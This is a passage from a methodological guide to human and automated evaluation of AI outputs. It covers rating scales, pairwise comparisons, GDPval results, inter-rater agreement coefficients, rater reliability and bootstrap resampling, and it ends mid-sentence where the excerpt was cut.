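Several newer tests of scale length use language models as raters. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) compared three-, five- and seven-point scales and favored five points. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a pair of models scored 0.263 on a set of health questions with a five-point scale and 0.254 with a seven-point one. That difference is tiny, and the method averaged the probabilities the models gave to each point, so it could produce fractional scores such as 3.7. A person using a five-point scale must pick a whole number, so extra points might help people more.

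The number of points is also hard to test separately from the labels. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had language models rate cover letters, a 2 meant "Unlikely" on the four-point scale, "Somewhat unlikely" on the five-point scale and "Very unlikely" on the six-point scale. A change in scores could come from the words as easily as from the number of points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) uses a cleaner design, also with language models. It has 16 scales, which are continuous or ordinal, have 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and may or may not include negative numbers, and it compares only scales that differ in one of these respects. To put the scores on a common range, it uses

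$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

Linear rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 turns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 0.75, the same as a 15 on a scale from 0 to 20. But this matches only the ends of the scales, and raters may still be more willing to give a 4 out of 5 than a 15 out of 20. Evaluators could test this with people.

When most outputs are good enough for the top of a rating scale, the leading systems get similar scores, as they did in WMT25's human evaluation. Raters judged 16 systems in 10 languages on the same 46 open-ended questions, scoring naturalness, instruction following and coherence. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall average, 6.13 out of 7, and the tenth system had 5.87. Naturalness separated the systems most, with averages from 3.88 to 5.94. The two leaders, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 0.14 points apart on naturalness but only 0.01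 or 0.02 apart on the other two criteria. An evaluator who expects such high scores could define more levels near the top, such as one for answers that merely follow the instructions and another for answers an expert would be happy to have written. The plan for WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) again combined human and automatic evaluation.

### Turning comparisons into scores

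Raters can also separate good outputs by comparing them directly. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had 194 designers, web developers and researchers make 4,075 pairwise comparisons of websites and apps built by ten AI tools. For each pair, built from the same brief, the experts answered "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" and could not declare a tie. Jung and colleagues avoided asking which design the experts liked more because they wanted professional judgments, not personal taste.

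The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each system i a strength $z_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

The analyst chooses the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose system A beats system B in 60 percent of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1), and B beats C in 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1). The model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. This works only if a single strength per system is enough to explain raters' choices. The prediction could be far off if raters prefer A to B for its humor and B to C for its plots, but judge A against C mostly on endings.

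Evaluators often publish the strengths as Elo ratings, which come from chess and in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. *WorkFactory* (2026) computes intervals for such ratings by resampling the tasks.

Comparing every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, since 100 stories form 4,950 pairs, but raters don't need to see them all. One dataset that Licht and colleagues used has 935 campaign ads and 9,489 comparisons, about 2 percent of the possible pairs. The comparisons must still connect all the outputs, directly or indirectly, for the same reason that raters need shared answers before an analyst can compare their severity.

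Best-worst scaling gets more out of each set. When a rater picks the best and the worst of four stories, the choice settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only the order of the two in the middle. Each story's score is

$$s_i = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{appearances}}$$

In best-worst scaling, a story that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in three and worst in one scores (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1. Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, used sets of four and put each text in eight sets, which allows 17 possible scores. For 100 stories, this design takes 200 sets and 800 readings, while having five raters score every story takes only 500.

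Seven graduate students tried the task on parts of Haider and colleagues' data, which consisted of nineteenth-century foresters' descriptions of how common various animals were. Cohen's kappa between pairs of students averaged 0.59 for their choice of the best text and 0.60 for the worst. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, used the method to grade how strongly chatbot replies praised the user. Two of them reached 0.750 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In both studies the raters judged the intensity of a single quality, which is probably easier than judging whether a story is good.

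### What comparisons gain and lose

Raters who compare outputs don't need a shared scale. A strict rater and a lenient one may give the library story a 3 and a 5 but still agree that it is more coherent than the alternative. Licht and colleagues cite several studies in which people's pairwise choices produced more robust rankings of texts than their direct ratings did.

The main drawback of pairwise comparisons is that they don't measure absolute quality. Adding the same number to every Bradley-Terry strength changes none of the predictions, so a system can lead a ranking even if all its outputs are poor. In UI-Bench, the leading tool won 67.5 percent of its comparisons, but Jung and colleagues point out that the ranking covers only AI tools, since they included no human designs.

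A choice also doesn't measure how much better the winner was. Suppose raters compare systems A and B from the earlier table and always prefer the answer with the higher score, and that the two systems' scores for a prompt are unrelated. B would win 53 percent of the comparisons, A would win 37 percent, and 10 percent would be ties. B would look clearly better, although 30 of its 100 answers got the lowest possible score. Raters could instead answer on a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer A" to "Strongly prefer B", like one of the scales in *Randomness, Not Representation*, but they would then need to agree on what "strongly" means, which removes some of the advantage of comparing.

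In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals both compared and rated AI-made images, videos and web designs. On one set of ad images, two models averaged almost the same for following the prompt, 4.00 and 4.03 out of 5, but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. A count of wins would show that raters preferred one model but not why. The professionals also agreed more closely about whether a design followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues argue that disagreements about appeal are often legitimate differences in taste, and that evaluators should report them instead of averaging them out.

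Evaluators need a rule for counting ties. A system with 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses has a success rate of 50 percent if ties count as wins, 40 percent if they count as half a win, and 37.5 percent if they are left out. When raters cannot declare a tie, they have to guess, which adds noise but also keeps them from using ties to avoid hard decisions.

The position of the outputs can also affect the choice. If raters pick the left-hand story 60 percent of the time when both are equally good, a system that always appears on the left will seem better than an equal rival. Showing each system on the left in half of the comparisons brings the expected result back to 50 percent. Randomizing the position doesn't correct for a preference for longer answers, because raters can see the difference in length whichever side the longer answer is on. The legal texts in *JudgmentBench* showed how strongly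 length may influence such choices.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, shows how these issues affect a prominent result. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks, and completed each task themselves. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled human and AI versions and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

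The published results cover 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. That figure counts ties as wins, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent if any comparisons were tied. With ties in 20 percent of comparisons, it would score 60 percent.

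The experts could also sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and Grok's outputs occasionally mentioned Grok by name. The experts' preferences also combined appearance, on which Claude did especially well, with accuracy, on which GPT-5 did especially well. Pairs of experts agreed 71 percent of the time.

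Scores have since risen a great deal. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9 percent wins or ties for GPT-5.5, 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With several models above 80 percent, comparison with the professionals' work is no longer a very good way to tell the best models apart. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the professionals' work over time with work by stronger models. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval.

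Other groups now use the tasks with language models as judges. In GDPval-AA, a model compares two systems' work directly, and the results are converted to Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists this test as an additional evaluation, outside its main index. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also uses a model as judge, but still compares each system's work with the professional's version. Three judge models agreed with one another in 72.3 to 77.2 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for the experts, but the models may agree because they share biases. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with human experts only 66 percent of the time, and they still recommend expert comparison.

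High GDPval scores are compatible with the much harsher results from Epoch AI, whose graders found that no model met the standard for its employees. The two evaluations used different tasks and different criteria, and work can be as good as one professional's version and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

### What to report about a scale

The table shows what an evaluator should report, with examples from the invented evaluation and from a comparison study that had the 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses above.

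| What to report | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | "How helpful is this answer to the person who asked?" | "Which answer would help this person more?" |
| Labels | 1 = no help at all, 5 = solves the whole problem, with descriptions for 2 to 4 in an appendix | "Left", "Right", "No difference" |
| Number of points | 5 | 3 |
| Order of presentation | One answer at a time, in a different random order for each rater | Side by side, each system on the left half the time |
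| Ties | Equal scores stay equal | Raters may choose "No difference", and ties count as half a win |
| Full distribution | 20 ones, 75 twos, 145 threes, 205 fours, 55 fives | 30 wins, 20 ties, 50 losses |

The exact wording matters because a rater asked "How helpful is this answer?" may think of any reader. When the question adds "to the person who asked", the rater should not count advice that ignores that person's circumstances as helpful. If raters worked in another language, the evaluator should publish the question in both languages.

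Readers can calculate the mean of 3.4 from the distribution and see that 19 percent of the ratings were a 1 or a 2. Those who think a harmful answer is more than one point worse than a useless one can assign different values to the ratings and recalculate the result. Ideally, the evaluator also publishes every rating with anonymous labels for the item and the rater, because the totals don't show whether the 20 ratings of 1 went to a few bad answers or came from one strict rater.

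## Inter-rater agreement: what the coefficients mean and how to report them

When an evaluator publishes every rating, readers can calculate how closely the raters agreed, but the result depends on the coefficient they use. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people used a scale from 0 to 2 to score a university chatbot's answers about postponed exams. For correctness, the same 129 ratings gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, a weighted kappa of 0.60 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69.

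The coefficients differ because they answer different questions.

| Coefficient | Question |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do two raters give the same score? |
| Cohen's kappa | How much more often do two particular raters agree than if each had handed out their scores at random? |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same, for three or more raters, who may be different people for each item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much smaller are disagreements about one item than differences between ratings picked at random from the whole study? |
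| Gwet's AC1 | How often do raters agree, after a deduction for guessing that shrinks when one answer is very common? |
| Intraclass correlation | What share of the variation in scores comes from differences between items? |

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement, $P_o$, is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It does not correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who choose "pass" or "fail" by tossing a fair coin will agree about half the time.

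Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

$p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that the first and second raters give score c. Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs, each passes 50, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

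Fleiss' kappa extends this to more raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If four of five raters pass an answer, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, which gives 0.60. $P_o$ is the average of these shares over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of $p_c^2$ over all scores, where $p_c$ is the share of ratings from all raters with score c.

In their basic forms, both kappas penalize a 4 against a 5 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a four-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and with quadratic weights it counts 16 times as much. Partial credit explains much of the spread in Farinas and colleagues' figures, because often one of their raters gave a 1 for correctness and another gave a 2.

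Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the study. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skip items. The analyst chooses the distance to suit the scale. The ordinal form measures the distance between scores c and k by how many ratings lie between them:

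$$\delta_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of ratings with score g. The invented evaluation had 20 ones, 75 twos, 145 threes, 205 fours and 55 fives. The distance between a 3 and a 4 is therefore 350 − 175 = 175, while the distance between a 1 and a 2 is 95 − 47.5 = 47.5. After squaring, a split between 3 and 4 counts almost 14 times as much as a split between 1 and 2. If a 1 means that the advice could hurt someone, the evaluator should check agreement on the 1s separately, because ordinal alpha gives it little weight.

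Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With q possible scores,

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

where $p_c$ is again the share of all ratings with score c. For two raters who each pass half the outputs, this gives 0.50, the same as Cohen's kappa. When one answer is much more common than the others, the two estimates move in opposite directions.

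### When nearly every output passes

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs from a good system.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 90 | 5 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 outputs, as in the earlier example, but each now passes 95. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for Cohen's kappa, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

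For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.89$$

This is the prevalence problem. It has led some researchers to treat kappa as broken and AC1 as the fix, but the right coefficient depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The raters failed ten outputs between them and never the same one, so they are no help in finding the bad outputs, and a kappa near zero is fair. A high AC1 doesn't show that raters can find them, since two raters who each failed a random 5 percent of outputs without reading them would typically agree on 90.5 percent and get an AC1 of about 0.90. But if the evaluator only wants to know roughly what share of outputs passes, both raters give the same answer, 95 percent.

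The table of counts is more informative than either coefficient because readers can use it to calculate agreement on each verdict. This agreement is twice the number of outputs on which both raters gave the verdict, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. It is 180/190, or 0.95, for "pass" and 0/10, or 0, for "fail".

A kappa near zero can also mean that the raters disagreed. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) had three physicians read 41 conversations between a diagnostic chatbot and a simulated patient. For each conversation, the physicians chose the more realistic of two patient replies or called them comparable. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. Won and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence problem and describe the raw agreement as substantial.

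The raw agreement was in fact low. Pairs of physicians gave the same answer for only 29 to 42 percent of the conversations, while choosing at random among three answers would give 33 percent. The most popular answer got about half the votes, far below the 95 percent in the example above. AC1 was also close to zero, at 0.06. At least two of the three physicians agreed in about 70 percent of cases, but random answers would produce a majority in 78 percent.

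AC1 rose to 0.48 for the 19 conversations in which the first physician, a gastroenterologist, picked one of the replies instead of calling them comparable. Won and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from cases outside a physician's specialty. Specialty may explain the gastroenterologist's answers, but the other two physicians agreed with each other on 42 percent of those 19 conversations, the same as on all 41.

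The same study has a real prevalence problem in another result. Three annotators checked 265 of the simulated patient's replies against the patient's file. They found that 0.75 percent contradicted it, and their AC1 was 0.98. If each annotator had flagged 0.75 percent of the replies at random, AC1 would also have been about 0.98. This AC1 therefore supports the claim that contradictions were rare, but it is not evidence that the annotators flagged the same replies.

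### Four intraclass correlations

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates reliability. It comes in several forms because the analyst has to decide whether differences in severity count as error and whether the result describes one rater or an average. With the variances of the invented evaluation, 0.5 for items, 0.1 for severity and 0.4 for the remainder, the four main forms are:

| | One rater | Average of five raters |
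|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement (severity counts as error) | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.50 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.83 |
| Consistency (severity does not count) | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.08) = 0.86 |

Absolute agreement for one rater is labelled ICC(A,1) or ICC(2,1), and consistency ICC(C,1) or ICC(3,1), depending on the labelling system. A k in place of the final 1 means an average of k raters. A simpler form, often written ICC(1), is for studies in which different people rate each item. It counts differences in rater severity as error because it cannot separate them from the remaining variation.

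The choice between consistency and absolute agreement should depend on how the evaluator will use the scores. If every rater scores every system, differences in rater severity cancel out when systems are compared, so consistency is the relevant form. If different raters score different answers, or an answer has to reach a pass mark, the evaluator needs absolute agreement.

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) illustrates the difference between absolute agreement and correlation. Two raters scored each simulated consultation, and absolute agreement for a single rater was 0.57 overall. Correlations between pairs of raters on the separate dimensions ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92, because the raters' rankings of the consultations were more similar than their scores. The researchers then averaged the two ratings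 and compared AI and human consultations on the same cases.

An ICC also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the system in the invented evaluation improves until nearly all its answers are good, and the item variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The raters are as strict and as erratic as before, and one rating is still typically off by about 0.7 points, but absolute agreement for one rater drops from 0.50 to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. A lower ICC alone therefore doesn't show that one group of raters was worse than another.

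### One rater and an average of several

Averaging K independent ratings leaves the differences between items alone and divides the error variance by K. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from that of a single rating:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, apply it to an existing collection of 11,075 drawings that 50 people had rated for creativity. The reliability of one rating was 0.39, and the median drawing had eight ratings. Their average has a reliability of

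$$\frac{8 \times 0.39}{1 + 7 \times 0.39} = \frac{3.12}{3.73} \approx 0.84$$

Most of the gain comes early. Two raters give 0.56, four give 0.72, and doubling the eight raters to 16 adds only 0.07.

Many studies average their ratings but report only the reliability of a single rater. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that studies should report the reliability of the averages, because those are what readers use. In their main example, 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all 13.

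They tested the prediction by collecting the whole dataset twice more on Mechanical Turk, with 13 new ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two collections had an alpha of 0.574, and the 13-rater averages had an alpha of 0.940. They also applied the Spearman-Brown formula using only two ratings per pair, and its predictions closely followed the measured reliability up to 13 raters. Word similarity is much simpler than story quality, but the same formula applies to both.

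An evaluator can get a respectable figure for the average rating by adding raters instead of fixing bad instructions, so Wong and Paritosh ask for the single-rater figure as well. The single-rater figure describes how well the rating process works, while the figure for the average describes the data that people will use. The formula requires raters to make independent errors, so it fails if several of them consult the same chatbot.

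Confusing the two figures can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had 12 clinicians rate 17 possible health indicators, such as how much a person's sleep varies, on seven five-point questions. The table shows four of the questions.

| Question | Alpha, one rater | Consistency ICC, one rater | Consistency ICC, average of 12 |
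|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Novelty | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Confidence to act | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between alpha and the last column to severity, meaning that the clinicians used the scale differently but agreed on which indicators were better. The middle column shows that severity explains only a small part of the gap. For novelty, ignoring severity raises the coefficient only from 0.46 to 0.50, while averaging 12 raters raises it from 0.50 to 12 × 0.50/(1 + 11 × 0.50) = 0.92. Individual clinicians disagreed a good deal about which indicators were novel, but their average is reliable because there were 12 of them.

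### Coefficients need intervals

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared human interpreters with speech translation systems. Before the main scoring, two experts independently rated the language quality of five human performances. The ICC for absolute agreement looks excellent at 0.926, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.270 to 0.992. For accuracy of meaning, the ICC was 0.970, with an interval from 0.741 to 0.997.

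The intervals are wide because one unusual performance among five can change the result, and because two raters provide only one difference in severity from which to estimate how much raters vary. Ding judges reliability by the interval, as Koo and Li recommend, and so describes agreement on language quality as anywhere from poor to excellent. The experts then scored everything else together and settled differences by discussion, so the main results contain no independent ratings that could improve the estimate.

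Seventeen items are better than five but still few. For the clinicians' ratings of novelty, alpha was 0.46 with an interval from 0.26 to 0.58. Kim and colleagues calculated their intervals with the bootstrap.

An evaluator who ignores the interval may hire too few raters. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability T:

$$K = \frac{T}{1-T} \cdot \frac{1-\rho_1}{\rho_1}$$

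Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wanted their ratings of AI drawings to have a reliability of at least 0.75. In a pilot with 30 drawings, the single-rater reliability for creativity was 0.33, so averaging seven raters would be enough. They planned for the lower confidence bound, 0.21, and hired 12 raters per drawing. In the main study, the 12-rater average had a reliability of 0.80, which implies a single-rater reliability of 0.25. With seven raters, the reliability would have been 0.70, below their target.

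### Is 0.6 good enough?

Papers often justify their ratings with a fixed threshold, such as "above 0.6 is acceptable". Two sets of thresholds are common. Landis and Koch (1977) call values above 0.6 substantial and those above 0.8 almost perfect. Krippendorff (1980) would discard data with agreement below 0.67 and draw only tentative conclusions below 0.8. Landis and Koch would therefore call an agreement of 0.65 substantial, while Krippendorff would discard the data.

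*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations of generated text and found that 24 reported agreement. The average was 0.62 for the papers that used Krippendorff's alpha, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa. By Krippendorff's strict standard, most of the evaluations that reported agreement are too unreliable to use.

Fixed thresholds are a poor standard because they ignore the study's design, though they do prevent authors from changing the standard after seeing their results and make low agreement harder to excuse. Two raters who agree on 90 percent of outputs can have a kappa of 0.80 or −0.05, depending on how many outputs pass. The creativity ratings in *PainterBench* had an ordinal alpha of 0.25 for single raters, far below every threshold, yet their averages were reliable enough to compare models. If one person decides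 whether a piece of medical advice goes to a patient, a single-rater reliability of 0.6 means that 40 percent of the variation in those decisions is error, which seems too much.

An evaluator can still use a threshold by setting one in advance for the figure that matters in the study, as Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender did for the reliability of their raters' average. Their threshold of 0.75 was a conventional value from Koo and Li's guidelines, so it was still somewhat arbitrary. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual cutoffs should apply to averages at all. Reporting the error in points may be more useful, because someone who knows what a point on the scale means can decide whether the error is small enough. In the invented evaluation, one rating is typically off by 0.71 points and an average of five by 0.32.

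### Agreement or correlation

Amidei and colleagues think the demand for agreement is part of the problem. Two people can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful, so expecting identical scores is unrealistic. They think it matters more whether one judge's scores predict another's, and they recommend reporting a correlation coefficient alongside an agreement coefficient.

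Krippendorff's standard objection to using correlation as a measure of agreement is that correlation measures how well the scores fit a straight line, Y = a + bX, while agreement requires Y = X. The lenient and strict raters from the discussion of z-scores scored the same four answers 3, 4, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 3, 4. Their correlation is 1, but they never give the same score, and Cohen's kappa is −0.33. The ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.57 for absolute agreement.

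Whether these raters agree depends on how their scores will be used. They are interchangeable for choosing the best of the four answers, so a low kappa would be misleading there. But they would give different results if the evaluator wanted to know which answers deserve at least a 4, because one rater would pass three answers and the other only one. A rater who squeezes every score between 3 and 4 can also correlate well with one who uses the whole scale, which matters if the evaluator averages their scores.

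Differences of opinion are a weaker reason to use correlation than Amidei and colleagues suggest. Correlation isn't affected when one rater is consistently stricter than another, but differences in taste can lower it. If one reader loves experimental stories and another can't stand them, their scores for ten stories may correlate negatively, although both opinions are valid. A low correlation is just as hard to interpret as a low kappa, because it can come from taste, carelessness or stories that barely differ.

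### Disagreement as information

Some disagreement between raters may reflect real differences in how people read rather than error. Amidei and colleagues held several rounds of discussion and trial ratings while developing guidelines for judging computer-written questions, but raters still disagreed on some points however the guidelines were worded. They attribute such differences to background knowledge, education and preconceptions about language, and warn that removing them could lead developers to ignore how varied real readers are.

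A lone dissenter may also have noticed a problem that the others missed. In Kim and colleagues' study, 11 of 12 clinicians rated the link between irregular sleep and depression a 4 or 5 for validity. The twelfth gave it a 1 because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep, so the two measures overlap. This objection is serious, but readers would not learn of it from the average rating of 4.17.

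Careless ratings look the same as real differences in taste. An evaluator who treats all disagreement as information can't tell when raters aren't reading, as many of Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers were not. Repeat ratings help to separate the two. Suppose each rater in the invented evaluation later scores some of the same answers again without recognizing them, and the squared difference between a rater's first and second scores averages 0.6. Each score contributes half of that, so inconsistency accounts for 0.3 of the remainder variance of 0.4. That leaves only 0.1 for stable differences in taste, so most of the disagreement that severity doesn't explain is noise.

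Whether disagreement means that a rater is wrong also depends on the criterion. Two raters who disagree can both be right about whether a story is moving, but not about whether an answer gives the correct deadline. Even when disagreement is legitimate, a low coefficient doesn't show how the scores differ. To show that, the evaluator has to publish the distribution of scores and, if there are enough raters, break it down by rater group. High agreement within one group doesn't mean that other groups would agree with it. Lee and colleagues' pairs of researchers, for example, agreed internally but diverged from one another.

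### Human agreement as a yardstick for automatic graders

Evaluators who replace human raters with a language model usually compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. They reason that nobody should expect a grader to match physicians, for example, more closely than physicians match each other.

In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria for judging each reply, and a language model decides which criteria the reply meets. To check this grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for a sample of replies. It then scored the model against the physicians, and each physician against the others, and found that the model did about as well as a typical physician. This check matters because published HealthBench results, such as the 0.724 that Kim and colleagues report for their own system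 and the 0.598 they give for OpenAI's o3, rely on automatic grading.

OpenAI used macro F1, which averages the agreement on "met" and on "not met" so that both verdicts count equally, even if one is more common. For the two raters who agreed on 90 passes and no failures, macro F1 would be the average of 0.95 and 0, or 0.47.

Matching a typical physician makes the grader a reasonable substitute for one physician, but not for a panel. Nor is human agreement a ceiling. One person's ratings contain noise, so a grader without any noise would agree with each rater better than the raters agree with one another. If the grader's scores tracked the true differences between items perfectly, their correlation with the average of K raters would be

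$$\sqrt{\rho_K}$$

with the consistency form of the ICC as $\rho_K$. The table gives expected correlations in the invented evaluation.

| | With one rater | With the average of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| A flawless grader | 0.75 | 0.93 |

If pairs of raters correlate at 0.56, an LLM judge that correlates at 0.69 with the five-rater average is about as good as one more person, because a sixth rater would also correlate at about 0.69 with that average. A developer who mixes up the columns might compare 0.69 with 0.56 and announce that the judge is better than a person. GDPval's comparison, 66 percent for the automated grader against 71 percent for the experts, is fair because both figures describe agreement with single experts.

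The ceiling can also show that a grader has little room left to improve. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender trained a program to predict the average creativity ratings of AI drawings, and its predictions correlated with them at 0.84. The ratings had a reliability of 0.80, so even a perfect program would reach only about 0.89. But the predictions also rose with the amount of ink in a drawing. If raters favor elaborate drawings regardless of the idea behind them, a program can come close to the ceiling partly by learning to do the same.

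Similar averages are weaker evidence of agreement than similar scores on individual answers. Farinas and colleagues compared their raters with GPT-5.4, which graded the same answers. For groundedness, meaning whether the university's documents supported an answer, the model's average was within 0.04 points of the human average on the scale from 0 to 2. For correctness, it was 0.20 points higher. On individual answers, agreement between the model and the raters was only slight to moderate, and it was worse for bad answers, which people most need a grader to catch.

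### What to report

Some of the papers that Amidei and colleagues reviewed reported a "kappa" without specifying which one, and nine of the 24 that reported agreement used a coefficient that didn't suit their data. Almost none gave the number of items used to calculate the coefficient, and few mentioned whether the raters had worked independently. Readers need these details to interpret the result.

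For the invented evaluation, the evaluator could write: "Five raters independently scored the same 100 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation for consistency was 0.56 for one rater (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.64) and 0.86 for the average of five (0.81 to 0.90). For absolute agreement, the figures were 0.50 and 0.83." These intervals come from the usual formula for normally distributed scores. The absolute-agreement figures also need intervals, which will be wider because five raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters in general differ in severity.

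The evaluator should also report each rater's average score, which shows severity directly, and the share of rating pairs that matched exactly or came within a point. For pass-or-fail ratings, the evaluator should include the table of counts next to any kappa or AC1. A study with several criteria or groups of raters should report agreement separately for each, since it can vary widely, as it did across WMT25's language pairs. If raters discussed their scores and submitted a joint verdict, the evaluator should compute agreement from the scores they gave before the discussion.

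## The bootstrap and the choice of what to resample

The system in the invented evaluation averaged 3.4 out of 5, but other prompts or other raters would have given a different average. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the average over many repeats of the study. Evaluators can rarely afford even one repeat. With the bootstrap, they instead draw new samples from the ratings they already have and measure how much the average varies across those samples.

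### The algorithm

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some parts of the data appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the result, such as the average, from the new sample.
3. Repeat these two steps some thousands of times.
4. Sort the recomputed results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 percent confidence interval.

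The standard deviation of the recomputed results is the bootstrap standard error. If the method works, intervals built this way cover the true value in about 95 percent of studies.

Suppose three raters have scored four answers, with an average of 3.42.

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

An evaluator who resamples whole answers might draw answers 2, 4, 4 and 1. The weak answer 4 now counts twice and the strong answer 3 has dropped out, so the average falls to 2.83. An evaluator who also resamples raters might then draw A, C and C, which gives this table:

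| Answer drawn | Rater A | Rater C | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The average is back up to 3.25, because the strict rater B has dropped out and the lenient rater C counts twice.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, considers 1,000 resamples, where older advice was to stop, enough for a rough interval but recommends 10,000 for routine use. Hesterberg argues that extra resamples take little computer time and that two people who analyze the same data shouldn't reach different conclusions because of the random draws. Extra resamples don't make up for a small study, because the recomputed averages cluster around 3.42, the average in the data, rather than around the true average. They show how precise the estimate is but don't improve it.

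### The true standard error

The formula for the variance of the average follows from the four-part model of a score. In a crossed design, the average of all the scores is the overall mean plus the average of the N item effects, the average of the R severities and the average of the NR remainders. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\text{item variance}}{N} + \frac{\text{severity variance}}{R} + \frac{\text{remainder variance}}{NR}$$

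For the invented evaluation this is

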